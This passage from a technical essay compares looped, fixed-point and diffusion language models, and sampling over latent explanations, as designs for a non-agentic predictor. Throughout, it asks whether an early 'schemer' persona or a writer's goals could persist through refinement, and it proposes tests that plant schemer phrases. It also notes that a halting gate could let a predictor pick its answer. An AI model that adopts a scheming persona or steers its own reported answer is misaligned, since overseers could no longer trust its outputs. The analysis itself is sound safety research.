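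Another concern is that training could lead the workspace to represent a writer's goals, even though the model never samples a word. Grau García and colleagues compress written reasoning into vectors and train the workspace to reproduce them. The workspace therefore learns to hold a summary of what the writer would have thought, which could include any goal the writer was pursuing.

### Continuous chain of thought

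Coconut, an earlier method, is harder to classify. It works like an ordinary chain of thought, but instead of choosing a token, the model uses the top layer's output vector directly as its next input, as Zhu and colleagues describe it. The model produces several of these "continuous thoughts" before it answers.

This carries more information between steps than written reasoning does, because the vector can record how confident the model was. The steps also involve no random sampling, so the same question always leads to the same thoughts. Strictly speaking, then, Coconut doesn't condition on its own samples.

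Coconut does condition on its own conclusions, though. Each thought stays in the input at its own position, and the model attends to it in the same way as the question when it computes later thoughts. A looped network overwrites its state and can correct an error in place, whereas Coconut can only add another thought after the bad one. Errors can therefore compound, and nothing in the input marks a thought as the model's own guess rather than something the user supplied. With sampled text, a designer can reduce errors by running the model many times and averaging the answers, but Coconut's thoughts involve no randomness, so every run would make the same mistake.

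A tester could compare the two designs by replacing an intermediate vector with one from a different question. A looped network that re-injects the question could use it to recover over the following loops. Coconut can also still access the question, but the replacement vector stays in its input until it answers. If later passes could rewrite earlier thoughts, this difference would disappear, and Coconut would closely resemble the workspace of 64 slots.

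## Adding steps by refining an answer until it settles

Most looped networks stop after a preset number of loops, whether or not their state is still changing. A designer can instead define the answer as the state that further refinement leaves unchanged. The number of steps then depends on the question, and the starting state may not affect the answer. For a predictor, it is important to check that the answer is the same from different starting states.

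### Answers defined by where a process stops

An equilibrium model applies a learned function f to its latent state z and the question x, over and over, until it finds a state that satisfies

z = f(z, x)

Such a state is a fixed point. The simplest way to find one is to keep applying f until z barely changes. Faster solvers estimate the fixed point from several recent states. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, explain that training can skip the intermediate steps too. A formula can give each weight's effect on the fixed point directly, using only the final state.

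An energy-based model learns a score, E(x, y), that is low when the answer y fits the question x. It starts from a rough answer and repeatedly moves it downhill:

y ← y − η × (the slope of E at y)

Here η sets the size of each step. The process stops at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. Each downhill step is a function of x and y, so this is a kind of equilibrium model. It adds a score, which lets a designer compare two stopping places and prefer the one with the lower score.

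The rule z ← 0.5z + 1 behaves well. From 0 it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and from 10 it gives 6, 4, 3 and so on, also towards 2. Each step halves the distance to 2, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. The rule forgets where it started. (It is also an energy-based model, with E = (z − 2)² and η = 0.25.)

When the rule z ← tanh(2z) is applied repeatedly, the value it settles on depends on where it started. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 but hardly changes small ones, so the rule roughly doubles a small z until it gets near the limit. Starting from 0.01, it gives 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95, and settles near +0.96. Starting from −0.01, it settles near −0.96. A tiny, arbitrary difference at the start therefore leads to a large, permanent difference in the result, even though nothing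 during the run is random.

Neither rule depends on a question. Adding a number b to represent the evidence gives z ← tanh(2z + b), where a positive b favours a positive answer. With b = 0.6, every starting value leads to +0.99. With b = 0.3, a starting value of −0.5 leads to −0.91, even though the evidence favours a positive answer. The starting value therefore matters most when the evidence is weak, which is when a predictor ought to report that it is unsure.

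### HRM and TRM

Interest in these methods grew after *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learned hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples. HRM has two small transformers, one fast and one slow. The fast one updates its state twice, using the question and the slow one's state, and then the slow one updates once. Two such cycles make a round, and HRM runs 16 rounds, which adds up to 384 layers. Each round starts from the previous round's final state, and training scores the answer after every round.

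*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argued that HRM's slow state is just the current answer in vector form and its fast state is working memory. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) makes this explicit. It uses a single two-layer network to revise a provisional answer, y, and a latent state, z. The network updates z six times using y, z and the question, then updates y once using y and z. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

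Jolicoeur-Martineau also doubted that HRM reaches a fixed point. HRM's training used a shortcut that is valid only at a fixed point, but the model's state was still clearly changing when training used it. TRM instead traces errors back through a full cycle of updates. It solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus when trained this way, compared with 56.5% when trained with HRM's shortcut.

Both models did well for their size on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, examined why in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks from the first version of the test, compared with about 40% on public ones. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about five points of HRM, so the two-speed design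 contributed little.

Refinement made a bigger difference. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of this gain came from training with many rounds, and running more rounds at answer time added less. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

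HRM had also trained on the example grids of the tasks in the test, with each task labelled by an ID, and it couldn't attempt a task whose ID it had never seen. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found similar results for TRM, which scored zero when given a wrong ID and reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. The ARC scores are therefore weak evidence that these networks do much serial reasoning when they answer.

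Sudoku provides better evidence. In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026), an ordinary network with 42 blocks of layers solved 2.6% of the hard Sudokus. A network of the same depth that ran two blocks 21 times solved 32.6%. Running it 16 times longer, with a training update after every segment, raised this to 74.7%. Adding HRM's two speeds raised it only to 76.5%.

### Testing whether the start matters

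Anil and colleagues introduced the test of changing the starting state. They call a network path independent if it ends up in the same place, or the same repeating cycle, wherever it starts. To measure this, they run the network on each question from a state of all zeros, then run it on the same question again from the final state it reached on a different question. The score is the average similarity of the two final states, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction.

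They also searched for the most damaging starting states. They trained two of their networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 ones. The network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of the mazes from its usual start but none from the worst starts. The network with a score of 1.00 solved all of them from both kinds of start.

Path independence requires the question to be fed in at every step. If it were supplied only in the starting state, a network whose answer didn't depend on that state couldn't use the question either. Training also affects path independence. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks on a simple counting task, starting half the examples from random noise. The networks became more path independent and more accurate, even on longer inputs than those in training. Penalizing networks for reaching the same state from different starts had the opposite effect, so the link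 between path independence and accuracy doesn't seem to be a coincidence.

A designer can also guarantee path independence by allowing only functions that always bring two states closer together, as 0.5z + 1 does. Such a function has exactly one fixed point. Anil and colleagues note that nobody knows how much this restriction limits what a network can compute, and they left their own networks unrestricted. For a predictor, the guarantee may be worth some loss of ability.

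Huang and colleagues later extended these results to harder puzzles. They trained TRM from random starting states, added a little noise at every step, and named the result EqR. On mazes with a single shortest path, their measure of path dependence fell from 28.6% to 1.3%, and accuracy rose from 44.9% to 82.2%. On Sudoku, where path dependence started at only 3.6%, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

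EqR also benefited from far more computation than it was trained with. Increasing the number of rounds from 16 to 64 raised its Sudoku accuracy from 86.4% to 93.0%. Running each puzzle from 128 random starts, and keeping the run whose state changed least at the end, raised it to 99.8%.

The share of starts that reach an answer depends on how the designer chose the starts, so it shouldn't be treated as the probability of that answer. In the rule z ← tanh(2z + b) with b = 0.3, any start above about −0.31 ends up positive. If the starts come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 62% of runs end up positive. With the same evidence but a standard deviation of 0.1, about 99.9% do.

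All these puzzles are meant to have one right answer, whereas a predictor often has to report that two answers are possible. A fixed point can represent this uncertainty. For example, repeating z ← 0.5z + 0.31 always settles at 0.62, the probability of rain in the sprinkler example. But these experiments don't show that training would find such a state. Many mazes in a common dataset have several shortest paths, only one of which is marked correct, and Huang and colleagues couldn't get stable training on that dataset. A predictor's training would have to reward the right probability instead of an arbitrary choice between answers.

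### Models built around a fixed point

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents FPRM, a looped transformer with 7 million parameters that updates its whole state at one rate. It rereads the question on every loop and stops when its state has nearly stopped changing. Sometimes the state oscillates instead of settling. For instance, the rule z ← 4 − z, started at 0, alternates between 0 and 4, although 2 is a fixed point. FPRM takes smaller steps when it stops making progress, and in this example a half-size step from 0 lands on 2. Smaller steps don't move the fixed points, so a rule like z ← tanh(2z) would still have two stable fixed points.

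*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents Attractor Models, which start from a better guess. In its language models, an ordinary transformer proposes an answer, and a smaller network refines it to a fixed point. The smaller network receives the proposal again at every step, but not the question, so if the proposal rests on a misreading of the question, the network has nothing independent to check it against. Leaving out the repeated proposal doesn't help, because only 12.4% of tokens then settled within the step limit.

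After training, the first proposals were so close to the fixed point that removing the refinement hardly changed the results. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad see this as an advantage because the finished model runs faster. But it also means the refinement added few useful serial steps, which is a drawback for a predictor that needs more of them.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, according to its developers. A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole grid is correct. The Maze-Hard task is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze.

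| Model | Hard Sudokus | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Attractor Model | 91.4 | 93.1 | – | – |
| EqR, one start | 93.0 | – | – | – |
| EqR, 128 starts | 99.8 | – | – | – |
| FPRM | 94.2 | 87.0 | 47.5 | 6.2 |

Some of these results are hard to reproduce. When Movahedi and colleagues trained the Attractor Model themselves, it solved 71.4% of the Sudokus instead of 91.4%. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) retrained FPRM, which Rusch had helped to develop, and it solved 83.7% instead of 94.2%. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. None of the puzzle results involve ordinary language, and Movahedi and colleagues say that showing this kind of reasoning carries over to other domains is an open challenge.

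### When to stop

Stopping when the state barely changes seems safe, but a slow process also changes very little at each step. Suppose every step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is less than 1. Huang and colleagues show that the remaining distance to the fixed point is then at most

(size of the next change) / (1 − L)

If the next change is 0.01 and L is 0.5, the state is within 0.02 of its final value. If L is 0.99, it could be 1.0 away. So a threshold is meaningful only if the designer knows roughly how fast the network settles.

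A settled state may still be wrong. In the original TRM, some runs settled firmly on incorrect answers, so choosing the most settled run could be worse than taking a majority vote. Choosing the most settled run became a good rule only after training with random starts and noise.

A learned halting gate can replace a threshold. HRM and TRM both have an extra output trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. Jolicoeur-Martineau used this output only to save time during training, but Huang and colleagues also used it to stop EqR at inference. With a limit of 1,024 rounds, the gate cut the average to 59 rounds, and accuracy on a sample of Sudokus fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%.

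Gates are less reliable elsewhere. Movahedi and colleagues tested a modified TRM on sequences of shuffles four times as long as those in training. It tracked 91.4% correctly when it ran for its full budget, but 65.3% with its gate controlling when it stopped. FPRM, which uses a threshold, tracked 98.1% correctly.

A gate that controls when refinement stops also gives a predictor a way to choose its answer. If an estimate passes through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 before settling at 0.45, stopping at 0.6 in effect chooses a higher answer. Once the state has reached a fixed point, the gate can no longer influence the answer because further steps don't change it.

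Park and Rusch also found that a network's state can keep changing after its answer is final. In HRM and FPRM, one slow oscillation near the solution often outlasts everything else and keeps the rest of the state moving. Removing this oscillation once the answer was final made FPRM settle about a quarter sooner, with the same answer. Removing it before the answer had stabilised reduced accuracy, so it seems to help earlier on.

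Their own model, QRR, gives each token's state an angle that cannot affect the answer, and ignores changes in that angle when it checks whether the state has settled. On the hard Sudokus, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. When QRR stopped, its answer was wrong 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. QRR failed to stop within the limit of 35,000 steps on 2% of the puzzles, while FPRM stopped on all of them. A predictor could flag such questions as unresolved, which is better than giving a wrong answer. On mazes with a single solution, however, QRR took slightly longer than FPRM, and the two had similar error rates.

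Running for too long can also do harm. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes an easy Sudoku with one blank row, which HRM solved in its first two rounds and then changed to a wrong answer. HRM even failed on a puzzle with a single blank cell. More steps can make a correct answer wrong only if that answer isn't a stable stopping point. Unlike HRM on these puzzles, EqR was still improving at 1,024 rounds after training with at most 16. Anil and colleagues found that extra steps generally helped path-independent networks and hurt path-dependent ones.

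### Is a provisional answer self-conditioning?

TRM computes each new answer from its previous one, which resembles a language model reading its own text. Strictly, this isn't self-conditioning, because the provisional answer is a set of vectors and TRM does no random sampling. But the rule z ← tanh(2z) shows that a process can lock in an arbitrary early value without sampling. It is therefore more useful to ask whether later steps can undo the provisional answer than whether it was sampled.

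TRM overwrites its answer, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can correct itself only by adding text that contradicts what it has already written. Huang and colleagues followed TRM through one hard Sudoku and saw it revise both right and wrong entries. In one cell it switched between 2 and 6, and tried 3 once, before settling. Training also gives TRM practice at correction, since each training round starts from its own unfinished answer and scores the result against the right one. That may be why TRM improves over the rounds, while GPT-OSS-20B got worse when it repeatedly revised its own written answers.

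Still, a network that can overwrite its answer won't necessarily correct it. TRM's path dependence on mazes shows that some of its early choices persist. If a network always reaches the same final answer after a tester replaces its provisional one, the provisional answer doesn't determine the result. Otherwise, the network has much the same problem as a model whose early text constrains its later output.

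The language-model version of the Attractor Model can revise its current answer but not its original proposal, which it reads again at every step. Like Coconut's continuous thoughts, the proposal involves no sampling but acts as permanent evidence for the network's first conclusion.

Anil and colleagues' swap test can check answers to individual questions as well as whole networks. In their counting task, answers were much more likely to be correct when the final states agreed, and the test needs no answer key. A deployed predictor could therefore run each question from two very different starts and withhold its answer if the results disagree. This would catch a network that had settled in two different states, but not one that always settled on the same wrong probability.

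## Adding steps by denoising: diffusion models

A refinement network suits a predictor best when its result doesn't depend on its starting point. Diffusion models also improve a rough draft over many rounds, but their starting point should affect the result. Each run begins with fresh randomness and produces one sample, and across many runs every possible text should appear in proportion to its probability.

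Text diffusion models come in two families. Masked diffusion starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Continuous diffusion starts from vectors of random noise and gradually removes the noise, producing words only at the end.

### Filling in blanks

LLaDA, the model that *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced, belongs to the first family. During training, the software picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, blanks out about that share of the tokens in a text, and has a transformer predict all the missing tokens at once. Each blank can draw on the text on both sides of it. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) writes out the loss that LLaDA's training minimises:

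loss = average of (1/t) × (the sum of −log p(original token | visible text) over the blanks)

A text of 100 tokens has about 10 blanks when t is 0.1 and about 90 when t is 0.9, so the factor 1/t keeps the heavily blanked texts from dominating the loss.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with the question followed by a row of blanks. In each round, according to *MDPO* (2025), the network makes a prediction for every blank, and the software samples a token from each prediction, then turns the lowest-confidence new tokens back into blanks. Each round leaves fewer blanks, until none remain.

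Each round is a full forward pass, so 20 rounds of a 40-layer network apply 800 layers in sequence. But between rounds, LLaDA keeps only the text it has filled in and discards its latent state, which a looped transformer would pass on. Any serial reasoning that continues across rounds therefore has to go through sampled tokens.

### Two blanks that must match

Suppose an answer has two blanks, and the only possible completions are AA and BB, each with probability one half. A perfectly trained network correctly gives A a probability of 0.5 in each blank. But if the software fills both blanks in the same round, it draws each letter independently. AA, AB, BA and BB then each come up a quarter of the time, so half of all runs produce mismatched blanks. Better training can't fix this, because the loss scores each blank separately. With ten blanks that must all match, only one run in 512 would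 be correct.

If the software fills the first blank in one round and the second in the next, they always match, because the network conditions on its own sample of the first letter when it predicts the second. A designer who switches to masked diffusion to avoid self-conditioning must therefore either fill the blanks independently and accept some clashes, or bring self-conditioning back.

Clashes are rarer when the network is confident. If AA has a probability of 0.99, filling both blanks at once produces a clash only about 2% of the time. Most software therefore starts with the positions where the network is most confident. LLaDA keeps the tokens with the highest probability, according to *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and Dream, a similar model, keeps those with the lowest entropy. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SetCommit*, point out that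 tokens can look reliable individually and still be inconsistent together, so their method also weighs the risk of a clash when choosing which tokens to fill in together. None of this helps when the evidence leaves two possibilities open, which is when a predictor most needs to represent both.

### Writing in any order

If it fills in one blank per round, a masked diffusion model does the same thing as an ordinary language model, except that it can write in any order. This follows from the loss. For a text of two tokens, averaging over all values of t gives

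loss = ½ [−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ [−log p(x₂) − log p(x₁ | x₂)]

The first bracket is the loss of an ordinary left-to-right language model, and the second is the loss of a right-to-left one. For longer texts, the same calculation gives the average loss over every possible order. Researchers call a model that learns this way any-order autoregressive, since "autoregressive" means each token depends on the ones already written.

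A perfectly trained model would produce the same distribution of texts whatever order it generated them in. In the example with the honest author and the schemer, about one run in ten would still end up with the schemer, whichever end of the text the model started from. So changing the order doesn't prevent a chance early sample from steering the rest.

Training on every order does have two advantages for a predictor. The model learns to predict any part of a text from any other part, so the evidence can come before or after the statement in question. We can also test the model's coherence by calculating the same probability in two orders. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.3, and wet grass a probability of 0.9 if it rains. The probability of both is then 0.27. If it also gives wet grass a probability of 0.4, and rain a probability of 0.5 if the grass is wet, the probability of both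 is 0.20. The two results should be equal, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

Trained models are imperfect, and the order in which they fill blanks greatly affects their accuracy. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) tested the effect of filling blanks out of order separately from the effect of filling several at once. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, filling the leftmost blanks first was 3 to 46 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model, than filling whichever blanks the model was most confident about. Filling several blanks per round instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. Clashes like AB were therefore a minor problem, at least on that test.

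A model that works out of order may fill in its conclusion first. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studied two LLaDA models and Dream. When the format set aside a single token for the answer, all three filled it in very early and then wrote reasoning around it. Delaying that token improved accuracy more than delaying a token of the reasoning by the same amount. A predictor's "true" or "false" is also a single-token answer, so the software would have to keep it blank until the reasoning was finished.

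Both studies support putting the reasoning before the answer. Masked diffusion therefore seems to reason best when it works most like an ordinary chain of thought, the method it would replace.

### Taking words back

LLaDA's early token choices are as permanent as those of an ordinary language model, even though the step that blanks out its low-confidence tokens is called remasking. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) describes this step as remasking only tokens from the current round, and *LLaDA-V* (2025) explains that tokens kept after a round stay in place.

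Other methods allow a model to withdraw earlier choices. SetCommit replaces vulnerable tokens when later context favours something else. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of 256 random tokens instead of blanks, and any of them can change in any round. In each round, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the software draws a new token for every position. It keeps the most certain tokens, in order of increasing entropy, until their total entropy passes 0.1, and replaces the rest with random tokens. If two positions were each split evenly between two tokens, each would have an entropy of about 0.69, so the software would keep only one of them, and the other could change to fit it in a later round.

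Blanking out a token again can repair a clash. If the two positions hold AB and the software blanks out the B, the network fills in another A to match the one that remains. But if they hold AA, blanking out either letter brings back the same letter, so the text can change to BB only if the software blanks out both at once.

The same applies to an author's character. If a text contains one of the schemer's phrases, blanking it out returns the model's probability that the schemer wrote the text to 0.10. If it contains five, blanking out one leaves that probability at about 0.999, because the other four are still evidence for the schemer. Revising one token at a time corrects tokens that don't fit the rest of the text, so an early stance that has already shaped everything around it tends to remain.

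DiffusionGemma corrects only some of its mistakes. Its developers asked it to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Its leading answer was first −1, then −15, and after five rounds the correct answer, −25. The ordinary Gemma 4 model wrote −1 and had to correct itself at the end. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* also reports cases in which the model "locks in" a wrong answer before its reasoning has settled. This was common when the right answer had a different number of tokens, because switching to it would have shifted everything after it. The researchers suggest that self-correction may depend on the answer staying uncertain for long enough.

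DiffusionGemma can revise only the current block. Once a block is finished, the software freezes it and adds it to the input for the next one. When the model reasoned before answering, it wrote an average of about 4,000 tokens per answer, or roughly 16 blocks. By the last block, it was reading about 15 blocks of its own sampled text that it could no longer change.

Its sampling settings are also a problem for a predictor. The software sharpens the probabilities before sampling, more strongly in later rounds. At the strongest setting, it raises each probability to the power of 2.5 and rescales the results, which would turn probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two explanations into 0.996 and 0.004. Sharpening makes a chatbot's text more reliable, but a predictor would almost never sample the less likely explanation. The second stage of training, which includes reinforcement learning, also systematically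 sharpens the model's probabilities.

That certainty doesn't always indicate accuracy. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma's confidence in the tokens it kept predicted whether its answers were correct in mathematics, but not in factual recall.

### How the strongest diffusion models compare

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled LLaDA's approach up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, beat both the original LLaDA and Dream on average.

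The DiffusionGemma report compares several diffusion models with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model that DiffusionGemma started from. The table gives percentage scores for competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench-v6). All models reason before they answer. The speeds were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

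| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, denoising | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

The first two rows show results from the same network, with the same weights. It scored 15 points higher in mathematics when it wrote left to right, one token at a time, than when it denoised. Denoising may not be the only reason for the gap, because the model also wrote longer answers in left-to-right mode, and its developers had trained it to finish denoising in as few rounds as possible.

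Diffusion models can perform well. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception, beat Gemma 4 in mathematics and programming. Its successor, Mercury 3, came out in October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are built for speed, and the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable.

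Denoising also suits some problems better than others. DiffusionGemma couldn't solve any Sudokus before it was fine-tuned on them. Afterward, it solved 84% and needed about 11 rounds instead of 41. A Sudoku has no natural left-to-right order and only one solution, so a wrong early guess will eventually conflict with something. Such conflicts don't correct early guesses on a question with two defensible answers.

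Earlier studies estimated that a masked diffusion model trained from scratch needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well, and a continuous diffusion model 20 times as much. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) substantially lowers the estimate for masked diffusion. It also cites work in which masked models eventually overtook autoregressive ones when both trained repeatedly on a limited amount of data. This could matter for Scientist AI, because statements that its designers can tag as facts are much scarcer than ordinary text.

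### Removing noise from vectors

Continuous diffusion avoids choosing tokens until the last step. ELF, a family of such models from 2026, represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each position. Its training method, called flow matching, mixes the true vectors, x, with random noise. A time t sets the proportions, from pure noise at 0 to clean text at 1. The network sees the mixture, z, and makes an estimate of the clean vectors, x̂. Training minimises the squared error in the direction from noise to text, which works out as

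loss = average of |x̂ − x|² / (1 − t)²

To generate text, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves towards its current estimate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, describe the basic step, which in simplified notation is

z ← z + Δt × (x̂ − z) / (1 − t)

Here Δt is the length of the step. With four equal steps, the state moves a quarter of the way to the first estimate, a third of the way to the second, half of the way to the third and all the way to the fourth. Early estimates therefore move the state only part of the way, and the model can revise them.

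The two-blank example turns out differently here. Let +1 stand for A and −1 for B. At the start, the best estimate for both blanks is 0, halfway between the letters. After that, a perfectly trained network would give both blanks the same estimate:

x̂ = tanh(t × (z₁ + z₂) / (1 − t)²)

If the starting noise in the two blanks adds up to a positive number, both estimates become positive and the model ends up with AA. If the sum is negative, the model ends up with BB. With enough steps, the blanks match even though the model updates them together, and no sampled letter goes back into the input.

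The early commitment remains, however. As with the rule z ← tanh(2z), an arbitrary difference at the start grows into a firm choice. Replacing the starting noise would often change the answer, so a diffusion model that represented both possibilities correctly would fail a test of path independence on this question.

In a perfectly trained diffusion model, the share of starting points that lead to an answer equals that answer's probability, because training defines which noise the model starts from and what should come out. In this example, half of the starts lead to AA. In a refinement network, this share is little guide to the answer's probability. A predictor could estimate probabilities by running the diffusion model many times and averaging, provided that the software doesn't change the noise level or use other settings that favour some outputs.

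LaDiR, by Kang and colleagues (2026), applies continuous diffusion to reasoning instead of finished text. Grau García and colleagues say that it compresses written reasoning into vectors, as their own model does, and then uses diffusion to denoise blocks of these "latent thoughts". Their workspace might settle on an average of two explanations, but a well-trained denoiser should settle on one of them. LaDiR's vectors could still carry over a writer's goals, as theirs could. If a design finished one block and then used it as input for the next, the first block would also act as fixed evidence, much like DiffusionGemma's frozen text.

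### When the model reads its own estimate

Diffusion researchers already use the term "self-conditioning" for something narrower than its meaning so far. Ting Chen, Ruixiang Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the technique in *Analog Bits* (2022). Normally, a denoising network receives only the current noisy state. With diffusion self-conditioning, it also receives the estimate of the clean data that it made in the previous step:

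new estimate = network(noisy state, time, previous estimate)

The previous estimate can express uncertainty and isn't a random draw. DiffusionGemma, for example, feeds back an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B each have a probability of one half, the network receives the midpoint of their vectors, whereas sampling would give it only one of the two. To teach a network to use this input, DiffusionGemma's fine-tuning software supplies an estimate from an earlier pass in half of the training examples and zeros in the rest.

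The technique improves the quality of the text, but Zhang and colleagues found that it can also make a model repeat itself. They generated texts without a prompt from ELF-B, the smallest ELF model, and measured the share of 4-grams (sequences of four words) that had already appeared in the same text. For example, "the cat sat down and the cat sat down" contains six 4-grams, and the last repeats the first, so the rate is one in six. They called a text repetitive if its rate was above 1.92%, a level that only 5% of BBC news articles exceed.

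They then multiplied the previous estimate by a number between 0 and 1 before feeding it back, and kept all other settings the same. Each row of the table is based on 1,024 texts. The grammar score is a classifier's average rating of the sentences, out of 100.

| Feedback strength | Repeated 4-grams | Repetitive texts | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0% | 52.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.42% | 2.2% | 59.7 |
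| 0.4 | 1.55% | 21.6% | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.62% | 69.1% | 73.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.76% | 86.3% | 77.1 |
| 1 | 7.22% | 88.7% | 79.8 |

Repetition rose with every increase in the feedback. A separate model trained without feedback produced almost no repetition, which supports the view that the feedback causes it. But switching the feedback off in a model trained to use it ruins the grammar of its output.

Adding steps made the problem worse. Its average rate rose from about 2% with 32 steps to 7% with 64 and 15% with 128. This counts against using the technique to get more serial computation.

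Zhang and colleagues explain the repetition as a fixed point of the feedback. When they froze the noisy state and applied the feedback 200 times, the estimate almost stopped changing, and one direction in the vector space came to dominate. Texts whose estimates lay further along that direction were more repetitive.

Their fix targets that direction. They generated 4,096 texts, averaged the feedback separately for the most and least repetitive quarters, and took the difference. At every later step, they subtracted a small, fixed amount of this difference from the feedback. The rate of repeated 4-grams fell from 7.28% to 4.48%, and the grammar score barely changed. Subtracting a random direction didn't help. However, 74% of the texts were still repetitive, and subtracting more of the difference made the texts too similar to one another.

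Common quality measures can hide repetition. When Zhang and colleagues used another language model to score how predictable the texts were, the repetitive ones scored better. DiffusionGemma had a related fault partway through its training. With only 48 rounds per block, it often got stuck repeating the same tokens, which made it very certain of its predictions. The software treated this certainty as a sign that the text was finished and stopped early. In that case the repetition came from too few rounds, so adding steps doesn't always increase it.

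Text generated without a prompt is also very different from an answer to a question. A predictor's question stays in its input, which might keep the estimate from drifting. Still, the experiment shows that an early tendency can grow through feedback alone, before the model has chosen any words.

### Does an early stance survive?

There seems to be no published study of whether diffusion models keep a persona or stance that appears early in denoising. The closest evidence is about repetition and answers that models fill in too early, neither of which is the same as a persona or stance.

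LLaDA can't remove a phrase once it has survived a round, so the phrase should influence everything the model fills in later. DiffusionGemma could drop a single odd phrase, but probably not a stance that had spread through a whole block or into a frozen one. A continuous model might settle on a character because of its starting noise, without any phrase to trigger it. A tester could check the first two predictions by planting one of the schemer's phrases in an early draft and comparing the finished texts with those from drafts without it.

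The software can leave the position for "true" or "false" blank until the last round, then use the network's probability for "true" as the predictor's answer instead of sampling a word there. That probability still depends on the reasoning the model happened to sample in the other positions, so the predictor would still have to average over many independent runs.

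## Adding steps by sampling explanations and averaging over them

Averaging over independent runs works because of a basic rule of probability. If z is a latent explanation of the facts in a question x, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible explanation. The sprinkler example used this formula with two explanations and gave 0.62. Most real questions have too many explanations to list, since even twenty true-or-false statements have about a million combinations. The predictor therefore has to sample explanations, each with probability P(z | x), and average the answers.

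The formula also offers a way to add serial steps. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Bengio, treats a chain of thought as the explanation z. The paper points out that this helps when y is hard to infer from x directly, but it is easier to infer z from x and then y from x and z together.

The hard part is drawing explanations in the right proportions. We can easily say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained, but to say how likely it is that it rained given that the grass is wet, we have to compare rain with every other possible cause. In general, we can calculate a score for any single explanation by multiplying its prior probability by its likelihood. To turn that score into a probability, we would have to divide it by the total of all the explanations' scores, which we can't calculate.

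Language models have the same problem. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story that begins with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy cat that is no longer hungry. A model can easily score a middle sentence in which the cat eats a mouse, because it can calculate the probability of the whole story. But if it writes from left to right, it has to choose the middle sentence before it reaches the ending.

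### Moving from one explanation to another

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets around the missing total by comparing explanations two at a time. In its best-known form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the software holds one explanation, z, and proposes another, z′. It accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [score(z′) × q(z | z′)] / [score(z) × q(z′ | z)])

Here q(z′ | z) is the probability of proposing z′ from z. If the software rejects the proposal, it keeps z for another step. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so the unknown total cancels.

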